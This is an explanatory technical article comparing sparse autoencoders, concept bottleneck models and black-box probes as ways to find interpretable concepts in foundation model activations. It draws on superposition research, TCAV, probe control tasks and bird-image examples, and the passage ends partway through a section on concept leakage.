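# Sparse autoencoders, concept bottlenecks and black-box probes: three ways to get interpretable concepts from foundation model activations

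## Activations, concepts and what each method is trained on

Sparse autoencoders, concept bottleneck models and black-box probes all work with activations, the internal numbers of a large neural network. A black-box probe predicts an outcome directly from the activations. A concept bottleneck model first predicts properties that people have named, then uses those to predict the outcome. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations down into many components without using any names. Researchers compare the three largely to find out which can reveal a concept that no human named beforehand, and the answer depends a good deal on what each method is trained on.

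The network is usually a foundation model, which its builders train once on very large and varied data so that other people can reuse it for tasks the builders didn't anticipate. Examples include the language models behind chatbots and image encoders such as CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes image encoders as turning an image into a dense list of numbers, which other programs then use to classify the image, find objects in it or caption it.

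A network of this kind works in layers, and each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The list a layer produces for an input is the input's activation at that layer. We call this list *a* and its length *r*, which is usually in the hundreds or thousands. A list of *r* numbers is also a point in a space with *r* dimensions, and researchers call this space activation space. Each entry in the list is called a neuron.

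An embedding is an activation that summarizes the whole input. Modern image encoders cut a picture into small square patches and compute a vector for each. Some also supply an extra summary vector, which *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) uses as the embedding of the whole image. For encoders without one, the paper averages the patch vectors. A small detail, such as a pale ring around a bird's eye, may stand out in the activation of one patch but nearly vanish in the average.

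The example throughout is bird photographs from the CUB-200-2011 dataset, which has 11,788 images of 200 species, annotated with traits such as wing colour and beak shape. The species is the outcome, *y*, and the traits are the concepts, *c*. A concept is any property that an input may or may not have and that someone could, at least in principle, describe in words. The activation, *a*, is what a model such as CLIP computes from the photograph.

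### Why single neurons make poor concepts

If an encoder has learned the concept "black wings", the obvious place to look for it is a neuron that fires only for black wings. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found neurons roughly like this in the image classifier InceptionV1, including some that respond to curves at a particular angle and one that responds to dog heads in any pose. But they also describe a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Synthetic images optimised to make this neuron fire as strongly as possible contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element. This suggests that the neuron isn't responding to a subtle visual property shared by cats and cars.

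Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and polysemantic neurons are not unusual. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's behaviour for only 5,203 neurons (under 2%). Some of the others may have failed because GPT-4 wrote a poor explanation, but this would have to be true of a great many neurons for the idea of one neuron per concept to hold.

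The leading explanation is that if a model can use more concepts than it has neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) derives this from the pigeonhole principle. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use "superposition" to mean that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and they produced it in networks small enough to draw. In one experiment, they trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

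Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so projecting onto one feature's direction also picks up about 0.31 of each neighbouring feature (the cosine of 72 degrees). This interference does little harm as long as neighbouring features are rarely present together, and setting small readings to zero can filter out much of it. Rare properties are therefore the natural candidates for superposition, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, while common ones may need directions with less interference. Spaces with more dimensions have room for far more features than a plane does. A space of *r* dimensions has only *r* directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that are nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with *r*.

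Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far this carries over from toy models to CLIP. Superposition is also not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. A model might hold fewer concepts than it has neurons but store them along axes that do not line up with the neurons. Some rotation of the axes would then recover every concept cleanly, whereas under superposition no rotation can. According to the Alignment Forum essay, superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of what people observe, but the essay has no firm demonstration of the alternative in a real model. The difference matters in practice because superposition is the reason for having a sparse autoencoder learn more directions than the activation has dimensions, usually many more.

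### The assumption that concepts are directions

If neurons are the wrong unit, the usual replacement is a direction: a vector in activation space, or equivalently a weighted combination of neurons. A concept is linearly represented if moving along one direction means having more of it. The claim that models represent concepts in this way goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. In its additive form it reads

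*a* ≈ *x*₁*w*₁ + *x*₂*w*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*w*ₙ

where *w*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i* and *x*ᵢ is how much of that concept the input has. A photograph of a bluebird on a branch would contain a lot of the "blue back" direction, some "perching" and no "webbed feet". Only this last step is linear. Working out from pixels that a back is blue takes many non-linear layers. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect the arrangement anyway: each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's output, so the next layer can pick up a concept that lies along a direction in a single step.

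All three methods rely on this assumption, but on different parts of it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three meanings of "linear": a simple classifier can read the concept off the activation, adding a direction to the activation changes the model's output accordingly, and the activation is a sum of concept directions. A bottleneck with a linear concept layer requires the first. A sparse autoencoder requires the third, because it can only reconstruct an activation as a sum of directions. A black-box probe assumes the least. In its linear form, it requires the outcome to be readable along a direction, but a user can relax this requirement by adding a hidden layer.

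In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) collect evidence that some concepts are not single directions. For example, language models represent the days of the week on a circle. This refutes the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction. The weak version, that some features are directions, can't be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues want each claim of linearity to specify the model, layer, concept and data, which seems right.

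A concept probe's accuracy can depend heavily on which concept it is trained to detect. Concept probes are small classifiers that each detect one named concept in a network's activations. Researchers trained a network on records of the board game Othello, then trained probes to tell from its activations what was on each square. Linear probes for "black or white" were right only 62–75% of the time, while linear probes for "mine or yours" reached 99% on the same network. Anyone who has to name concepts in advance may choose slightly the wrong ones, as the researchers did with "black or white".

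A sparse decomposition usually aims for many more directions than the activations have dimensions, with the directions nearly perpendicular to one another and only a few active at a time. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that directions can meet all these conditions and still not match anything a person would recognise.

### Three training sets

A black-box probe is trained on pairs (*a*, *y*), where *a* is the activation of a photograph and *y* is the name of the species in it. It estimates *p*(*y* given *a*), the probability of each species given the activation. "Black-box" here means that the probe outputs no intermediate concepts. The term often refers to studying a model only through its inputs and outputs, but a black-box probe needs access to the model's internal activations.

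A concept bottleneck model learns from triples (*a*, *c*, *y*). It first estimates the concepts from the activation, then predicts the species from those estimates alone. If the first step is linear, it is a matrix *Q* whose rows are directions in activation space, one for each named concept. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained on (*x*, *c*, *y*), where *x* is the image, and also updated the image network. The version relevant to foundation models keeps the network fixed and uses *a* in place of *x*.

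The *c* in these triples takes the most work to collect, and it can be cruder than it appears. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes for the birds. Because they found the original annotations noisy, they set each attribute by majority vote within a species. If annotators marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow was labeled as having black wings. The resulting concept labels contain no information about an individual bird beyond what its species implies.

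A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from *a* alone. It learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from a long list called the dictionary. The dictionary is again a matrix, *D*, with one row per atom, but the rows have no names. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that might indicate blue plumage. Somebody has to look at the photographs that activate the unit to judge whether it does. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are best suited to finding unknown concepts. They define a feature as a number that the network computes, and a concept as a characteristic that one can put into words. An SAE feature becomes a concept only once a description of it has survived testing.

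| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Who supplies labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box probe | pairs (*a*, *y*) | an estimate of *p*(*y* given *a*) | whoever records the outcome |
| Concept bottleneck model | triples (*a*, *c*, *y*) | a matrix *Q* of named directions, and a prediction of *y* from the named concepts | whoever records the outcome, plus people who choose and annotate the concepts |
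| Sparse autoencoder | activations *a* only | a matrix *D* of unnamed directions | nobody during training; a person or a language model names the directions afterwards |

The rows of *Q* and *D* are vectors in the same space, so they can be compared. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) does this after training all three methods on the same activations. The comparison needs some care because a row of *Q* is a direction to measure along, while a row of *D* is a direction to add. When concepts overlap, as they do under superposition, the best direction for measuring a concept may differ from the one the model adds to represent it.

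### Three senses of "not named"

Claims that a method "discovers" concepts are hard to compare, because a concept can lack a name in at least three ways.

1. The word exists and the user knows it, but did not know that it was the answer.
2. The word exists but is missing from the concept set, the list of concepts that a bottleneck may use.
3. No human word exists.

Peng and colleagues use "unknown concepts" in sense 1. Their example is a researcher who knew what surprise was but not that it predicted how many people click on a headline. Similarly, a birdwatcher might have always known about wing-tip colour but only now learn that it distinguishes two gulls that are hard to tell apart.

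Sense 2 concerns what is on a model's list, regardless of what its user knows. Parisini and colleagues deliberately create such a case by leaving "solid wing pattern" out of a bottleneck that tells gulls from terns, although annotators had already labelled that trait. The two senses can overlap, since people often leave a trait off the list because they never guessed it mattered.

Sense 3 is the most exciting, but good examples are scarce. Elhage and colleagues offer a hypothetical one: AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some chemical structure that nobody initially understands. Olah and colleagues give a real but modest example. Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not anticipated this feature, but once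 they understood it, they described it in a sentence and called it a high-low frequency detector, which suggests that concepts may often lack a word only temporarily.

Polysemanticity is also easy to misdiagnose. A reader's comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher with little physics who studies a direction that tracks entropy. The reading rises when the system gets warmer, and sometimes also when two gases mix, so the researcher, who doesn't know the word "entropy", wrongly concludes that the direction is polysemantic.

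A simple test for senses 1 and 2 is to withhold existing labels and see whether the method still finds the concept. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports such a test, in which sparse autoencoders recovered known anatomical traits from images of organisms. It leaves novel findings to future work. Sense 3 has no label to withhold, so it needs a different kind of evidence. The later sections sort their evidence by sense because a method that succeeds in one may fail in another.

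## Black-box probes: predicting the outcome directly from activations

To train a black-box probe to distinguish gulls from terns, the user freezes the weights of a foundation model such as CLIP and updates only the probe. CLIP does not change during training, so it needs to compute each photograph's activation only once.

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Parisini and colleagues use a slightly larger probe with one hidden layer:

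*z* = ReLU(*Wa* + *b*)

*s* = *u* · *z* + *b*₀

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Each hidden unit uses one row of *W* to compute a weighted sum of the activation. ReLU sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The second line combines the units' outputs into a single score. The third line uses a sigmoid to convert that score into a probability, here the probability that the bird is a gull.

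Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln *p* for a gull and −ln(1 − *p*) for a tern. For a gull, the loss is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the loss the most. The user then measures accuracy on photographs held out of training, because a probe with hundreds or thousands of numbers per photograph can fit a small training set by chance.

### What the gradient shows

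The gradient of the score with respect to the activation lists how fast the score rises as each entry of the activation rises. For the probe above it is

*g*(*a*) = *W*ᵀ(*m*(*a*) ⊙ *u*)

where *m*(*a*) has a 1 for every hidden unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In other words, the gradient adds up the rows of *W* that belong to active units, each times its weight in *u*.

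An invented probe takes two-number activations and has weight rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1), *u* = (2, −1) and no biases. For a photograph with activation (3, 1), only the first unit is on and the gradient is (2, 0). For one with activation (1, 3), both units are on and the gradient is (3, −1). Raising the second entry slightly leaves the first photograph's score unchanged and lowers the second's, whereas with a linear probe both scores would change by the same amount, because the gradient is the same everywhere.

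So the gradient shows which small change to the activation would push the prediction towards "gull", but it doesn't identify the concepts involved or separate them. If gulls differ from terns in both bill and tail, the gradient combines the two differences into a single vector, which can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways. The highest-scoring photographs don't help much either, since they are simply photographs of gulls. Parisini and colleagues still use the gradient to weight directions by their relevance to the outcome.

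### From the outcome to a concept: TCAV

If the user replaces the labels "gull" and "tern" with "black wings" and "no black wings", the same method gives a concept probe. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues connected the two kinds of probe in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). In their standard example, they test whether a network's "zebra" score depends on stripes.

An analyst first gathers photographs of striped things (in some of their tests, 30 images from a search engine) and a set of random photographs. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart from the activations at one layer. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, *v*, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. The analyst then takes the gradient of the network's own zebra score at each zebra photograph and multiplies it by *v*:

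sensitivity(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *h* is the part of the network that turns the activation into the zebra score. The sensitivity is positive if a small step towards "striped" would raise that score. The TCAV score, short for testing with concept activation vectors, is a simple proportion:

TCAV = (zebra photographs with positive sensitivity) / (all zebra photographs)

The same formula works when *h* is an outcome probe on a frozen encoder. However, a linear outcome probe has the same gradient for every input, so its TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. The score also depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so a tiny sensitivity counts as much as a large one.

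Training on any two sets of photographs produces a vector, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, against different random photographs and keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5.

The concept doesn't have to be among the network's training labels, so the method is good at finding concepts that are unnamed in the first of the three senses, where a known word turns out to be the answer. But someone has to choose the positive and negative examples, so they must already have the concept in mind. In a partial exception, Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes, which no one had specified as a concept.

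### One label, several vectors

The "CEO" vector partly represented pinstripes because CEOs tend to wear them. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of mixing with synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, where they controlled which properties occurred together. In one version, triangles were the only red shapes, so the vector for "red" also partly represented "triangle". As a result, the TCAV score for "red" was high for the class "striped triangles", although colour plays no part in defining that class. The network was probably not relying on red, since it classified all 2,374 test images of that class correctly.

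The choice of layer matters too, and testing a single layer can't reveal whether others would give a different result. CAVs for shapes were more than 93% accurate on the synthetic images at every layer tested. Yet the TCAV score for "cross" suggested a positive influence on one class at one layer and a negative influence at the next. For 23% of the scores compared on the synthetic images, and 14% on a sample from ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers differed from the rest in the direction of the influence.

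The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for features that dermatologists look for in skin lesions. With random skin images as negatives, accuracy was only 50–65%. With images that experts had marked as lacking the feature, it rose to 60–75%, but the vectors for opposite concepts now often resembled each other. The only concept with a positive similarity to "regular vascular structures" was "irregular vascular structures". Both vectors had the same negatives, so each may represent the presence of any vascular structure. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical CAVs supports a meaningful TCAV score. This seems right, and the improved accuracy would have hidden the problem.

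### Readable does not mean used

Even a well-chosen concept probe can be accurate because it has learned the task by itself, in which case its accuracy may reveal little about the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this concern in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control.

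| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer gains 0.1 points on the real task and over 20 points on the meaningless one. The first column alone doesn't show this difference.

The bird data have the same weakness. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same trait labels, so a "black wings" probe can score well by detecting species labelled black-winged, such as crows, without detecting wing colour. Shuffling the trait labels among the species would give a comparable control. Testing the probe on species absent from its training data would be stricter still.

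*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes selectivity because it relies on a control task unlike natural language, in which "love" always gets the same tag even though it can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. This is probably because activations encode the word's identity, so success on the control task partly reflects information in the activations. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) adds that it is unclear how to build such controls for properties of whole sentences. Still, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a check on probe accuracy, and it is easy enough to measure that there is little reason to leave it out.

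Even a perfectly selective probe would not show whether the network uses the information. Networks encode plenty of information that their task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared models trained on tasks that required a linguistic property with models trained on tasks that did not, and probes predicted the property about equally well from both.

The usual reply is to intervene. A researcher changes the activation along a direction *d* of length 1 and watches what the network does. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which looks for the direction that controls the language a model writes in, uses both standard versions:

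steering: *a*′ = *a* + *αd*

removal: *a*′ = *a* − ((*a* − *μ*) · *d*)*d*

Steering adds the concept direction *d*, scaled by *α*, to the activation. Removal sets the activation's component along *d* to that of the average activation *μ* and leaves everything perpendicular to *d* unchanged. Random directions of matching size serve as controls, since a large enough change in any direction may disturb a network.

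The results of such experiments conflict. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed properties from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how much its word predictions suffered. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it hurt the predictions. Belinkov contrasts this with an earlier experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe's gradient to adjust a language model's activations and improved its performance on a test of subject-verb agreement. Both results can be right, because models use some of the properties that probes can read but not others.

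A failed intervention also doesn't prove that a model ignores the information a probe reads. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe to read whether a model doing arithmetic had a digit to carry. Moving the activation to the opposite value along the probe's direction was not enough to control the model's answer. The paper notes that the carry might still matter, because the test changed only one token at one layer.

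Steering can also fail because a direction that measures a concept well may not be suited to adding it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares the difference between the two class averages, Δ*μ*, with the direction of a standard linear probe, Σ⁻¹Δ*μ*, where Σ describes how neurons vary together within a class. If one neuron responds to both black wings and shadow, and a second responds only to shadow, a good probe subtracts the second from the first to cancel the shadow. Steering along that probe would also lower the second neuron, even though it doesn't respond to wings.

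When an outcome probe is trained on a frozen image encoder such as CLIP, the encoder supplies the activations and the probe classifies the image, for example as a gull or a tern. We can therefore study what information the probe relies on without claiming anything about how CLIP uses that information.

### Probes on new data in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on language models mostly confirms that a concept probe depends on the examples used to train it. *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2025) trained CAVs to detect attributes such as gender, religion and disability, which required texts with a label for each group. A gender vector trained and tested on a collection of biographies had an F1 score of 0.91, where F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Vectors trained on other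 datasets averaged 0.45 on the same biographies. The score for a bottleneck's concept layer fell further, from 0.92 to 0.11.

Their worst transfer result for CAVs, 0.08, came from vectors trained to detect mentions of race and then tested on identifying African American English in tweets. These are arguably different concepts under the same heading. The Othello experiments had the same problem with "black or white" and "mine or yours", and better training would not fix it.

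Part of the problem is how a detector summarises many activations. A language model has one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and an image encoder has one for each patch. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found that most tokens labelled as showing a concept score no higher than unrelated ones. Even at the best layer, only about 40% exceeded the 98th percentile of the unrelated tokens. But most images that contained a concept had at least one patch with an extreme score. Using these extreme scores to detect concepts gave an F1 of 0.83 on photographs from the COCO dataset, compared with 0.67 for averaging the tokens and 0.69 for prompting the model. The analysis needed labels for individual patches and words, which are more work to collect than one label per image.

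*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a clearer example of a probe failing in a new setting. A probe for truth, fitted only on episodes where the model dealt with an ally, stopped working at some layers when the model dealt with a rival. A probe fitted on both kinds of episode recovered the truth perfectly, so the activations still contained the information, but the first probe had learned a direction that tracked it only with allies. Shifting activations slightly along the second probe's direction still had no orderly effect on the model's behaviour. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar result in medical language models, where probes could read information that steering did not turn into better answers.

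*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) runs two controls, shuffled labels and random directions, and compares results with the spread of each control as well as its average. A score that looks well above chance on average may still fall within the range that random directions reach.

### When a probe beats the named concepts

Belinkov lists the need to define a property beforehand as one of the basic limits of probing, and describes one attempt to get around it as an isolated effort. In that attempt, Michael, Botha and Tenney trained a probe to predict a known property by way of hidden clusters. Some clusters matched familiar categories, such as whether a word refers to a person, and others were categories that common datasets do not annotate.

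An ordinary outcome probe gives less direct evidence that concepts are missing from the list. It can use anything in the activation, while a predictor restricted to named concepts can use only those. If the probe predicts gulls and terns much better than the restricted predictor does, something outside the list may matter.

Parisini and colleagues work out the best accuracy that the named concepts allow in an idealised setting, where concepts follow a bell curve and the outcome depends on the sign of a weighted sum of concepts plus noise:

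accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √(*K*/*R*)

*K* is the part of the variation in that sum that the named concepts can predict, and *R* is the rest. If the two are equal, accuracy is 75%; if *K* is three times *R*, it is about 83%. Noise in the outcome and a missing concept both add to *R*, so we can't tell them apart from low accuracy alone. The probe helps because it is also limited by noise but can still use the missing concept.

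The formula also implies that a missing concept can go undetected if the named concepts predict it well, because it then counts towards *K* and leaves hardly any gap. In their 600 simulated datasets, Parisini and colleagues varied how the missing concepts correlated with the named ones. The bottleneck did worse when those correlations conflicted with the relations among the named concepts than when they reinforced them, while the probe did about equally well in both cases.

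A gap can also have less interesting explanations. The probe may have a hidden layer while the concept predictor is linear, and a linear predictor can't capture a trait that suggests a gull among large birds but a tern among small ones. Or the concept labels may be noisy, with the right concepts on the list but often recorded wrongly by annotators. The invented accuracies below show how to tell the explanations apart. Each column starts from the same gap, 80% against 92%.

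| Input and classifier | Cause: flexible classifier | Cause: noisy labels | Cause: missing concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts, linear | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Named concepts, one hidden layer | 91% | 81% | 81% |
| Named concepts, carefully re-annotated, one hidden layer | 91% | 91% | 82% |
| The same plus one candidate concept | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Activations, one hidden layer | 92% | 92% | 92% |

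If flexibility caused the gap, adding a hidden layer to the model that predicts from the named concepts closes it. If the labels were noisy, careful re-annotation closes it. If neither helps but adding a new concept does, the list was probably incomplete. Real results will be harder to interpret, because these causes can occur together. With 200 test photographs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the one-point differences in the table would be well within sampling error.

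The comparison works only if annotators judge each photograph separately. With species-wide labels like those of Koh and colleagues, the traits nearly identify the species, so the named concepts would look complete even if they weren't. The classifier should also take the annotators' yes-or-no answers as input rather than a bottleneck's numerical scores, which can carry extra information about the outcome.

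Somebody still has to think of the candidate concept in the fourth row. The probe can indicate that something is missing from the list, which is the second sense of "unnamed", but not what it is or whether it is a trait of the bird. If most of the gulls were photographed on beaches and most of the terns in flight, the probe may have learned to recognise sand. Masking the background and retraining both predictors would test for that.

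## Concept bottlenecks: predicting through concepts that people have named

If a probe for gulls may have learned to recognise sand, one remedy is to give the final classifier nothing but traits of the bird. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) does this with a concept predictor, *q*, which gives each named concept a score, and an outcome head, *f*, which uses only those scores:

*ĉ* = *q*(*x*)

*ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

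The hats mark estimates. On a frozen foundation model, *q* usually applies the matrix *Q* to the activation. Annotators must label the concepts in the training photographs, but not in new photographs.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training regimes:

independent: *q* minimises Σ loss(*q*(*x*), *c*), and *f* minimises Σ loss(*f*(*c*), *y*)

sequential: *q* minimises Σ loss(*q*(*x*), *c*), then *f* minimises Σ loss(*f*(*q*(*x*)), *y*)

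joint: *q* and *f* together minimise Σ [loss(*f*(*q*(*x*)), *y*) + *λ* loss(*q*(*x*), *c*)]

Each sum runs over the training photographs. In independent training, the head learns from the annotators' labels, although in use it receives the predictor's estimates. In sequential training, it learns from those estimates, so it can adjust to systematic mistakes. For example, if the predictor often scores dark grey wings as black, the head can give that score less weight. In joint training, errors in the predicted species also change the concept predictor.

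The number *λ* sets how much the concept errors count. As it approaches zero, the concept labels stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary classifier. As it grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

On the bird data, the independent head trains on yes-or-no labels. The sequential and joint heads train on raw scores, which a sigmoid would turn into probabilities. This difference becomes important later because a score can carry more information than a yes-or-no label.

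### Birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the regimes on the CUB bird images and on knee X-rays from patients at risk of osteoarthritis. The X-ray outcome is a severity grade from 0 to 3, and the ten concepts are findings such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The knee columns below give root mean square errors.

| Training | Species error | Concept error, birds | Grade error | Concept error, knees |
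|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy by 2 to 7 points on the bird task. It doesn't lower accuracy on the knee task, probably because radiologists use these same ten findings to assign the grade, so the concept set was already close to complete. On the knee task, the sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

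The ordinary network has no concept layer, so linear probes predict the concepts from its activations. On the bird images, these probes made almost three times as many concept errors as the bottlenecks. If the user already knows which concepts matter, it helps to train the network on them directly.

In another experiment relevant to the sand problem, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. They gave each species its own kind of scene in training, then shuffled the scenes for the test. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7%, while the bottlenecks' errors were between 48% and 50%. Several species share each trait, so a trait appears against several backgrounds and is less closely linked to any one of them than a species is. But the bottlenecks' concept errors were roughly twice as high as on the original photographs, so the concept predictor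 had probably learned something about backgrounds too.

### Correcting a concept score

Because the head uses only the concept scores, a user can change one and see how the prediction changes. Suppose a head computes a gull score as 2 × "hooked bill" − 3 × "forked tail", and predicts a tern when the gull score is negative. With concept scores of 1 and 0.8, the gull score is −0.4, so the head predicts a tern. If the user sees that the tail isn't forked and sets that concept score to 0, the gull score rises to 2 and the head predicts a gull. Correcting a concept score in this way is called an intervention.

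On the X-rays, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with the radiologists' values reduced the grade error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, accuracy didn't rise much until several groups of traits, such as all the wing colours, were corrected. Raw concept scores have no natural value for "yes" or "no", so to correct them Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no".

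Independent training gave the best results once all the concepts had been corrected, probably because its head had learned from true concept labels. A joint X-ray model with a very small *λ* got slightly worse when given the true concepts, because its head had learned to use scores that no longer matched their names. Corrections were also less effective with a linear X-ray head, even though accuracy before correction was similar, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why. So accurate predictions of both concepts and outcomes don't guarantee that corrections will work.

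An intervention also changes only the model's score for a concept, not the patient. Correcting a model's swelling score might improve its arthritis predictions even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

### Who fixes the vocabulary

In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) write most bottleneck designs as one training objective and vary mainly where the rows of *Q* come from. Researchers have found sources that require less and less human labour.

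Expert labels require the most human work. Somebody chooses the traits, annotators record them for the training images, and no other trait can appear in an explanation. Shortening the list can also remove useful concepts. The bird dataset has 312 traits, but researchers usually keep only the 112 present in at least 10% of the data (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022, *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*). This excludes a trait shared by only two or three species, although it might be what distinguishes them from similar birds.

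The post-hoc CBM of Yuksekgonul and colleagues needs only a bank of example images for each concept. According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the method turns the examples into concept activation vectors, as TCAV does, and builds the concept layer from them. CLIP maps text and images into the same space, so its users can replace the examples with words from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph. In both cases, the people who compiled the bank or the graph determine which concepts the model can use. In *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024), a post-hoc CBM with 112 concepts identified 58.8% of the birds, compared with 76.7% for the original network.

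The label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues also doesn't need the examples. A language model lists visual features for each class, and CLIP scores how well each phrase matches each training image. A linear layer on any image encoder then learns to reproduce those scores. With 212 concepts, the model reached 74.4% in the same comparison. Yang and colleagues (2023) used much longer lists, by default 50 phrases per class, which comes to 10,000 for the 200 bird species.

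In both cases, the language model determines the vocabulary, and some of its phrases describe nothing visible. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) gives "loud music" as an example from the label-free CBM. De Santis and colleagues found "warm to the touch" on a concept list for photographs of skin lesions.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore check the language model's list against the images with Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text queries. For each training image, the detector receives the phrases written for that image's class and returns a box and a confidence value for each match. The method discards boxes below a confidence threshold, then removes any concept that has no box left in any image. It can't add concepts that the language model missed. The remaining boxes supply yes-or-no labels for training *q*.

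Most concept bottlenecks work on images, but researchers have also built them on language models to classify text. The concept layer scores properties of a passage, such as its tone, and the vocabulary of concepts is fixed in the same way as for images.

None of these models can output a concept that is missing from its list, which rules out any concept that has no word. A long list written by a language model can still reveal concepts in the first sense of "unnamed", where the user knows the word but didn't know that it mattered. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, trained 32 vectors to separate the 200 bird species, then replaced each vector with the nearest phrase from a large list written by GPT-3. Those 32 phrases gave 60.3% accuracy, and a user could learn from seeing which phrases were selected.

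### How concept scores leak

Joint training identified more birds than sequential training, although both used the same concept labels. Part of the difference may be leakage, where the concept scores carry information about the outcome beyond the named concepts. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a model whose only concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so yes-or-no answers can't separate them. But the concept predictor might give cats 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail, and give dogs the reverse. Every concept prediction would be correct, and the head could still tell the animals apart by checking which number was larger.

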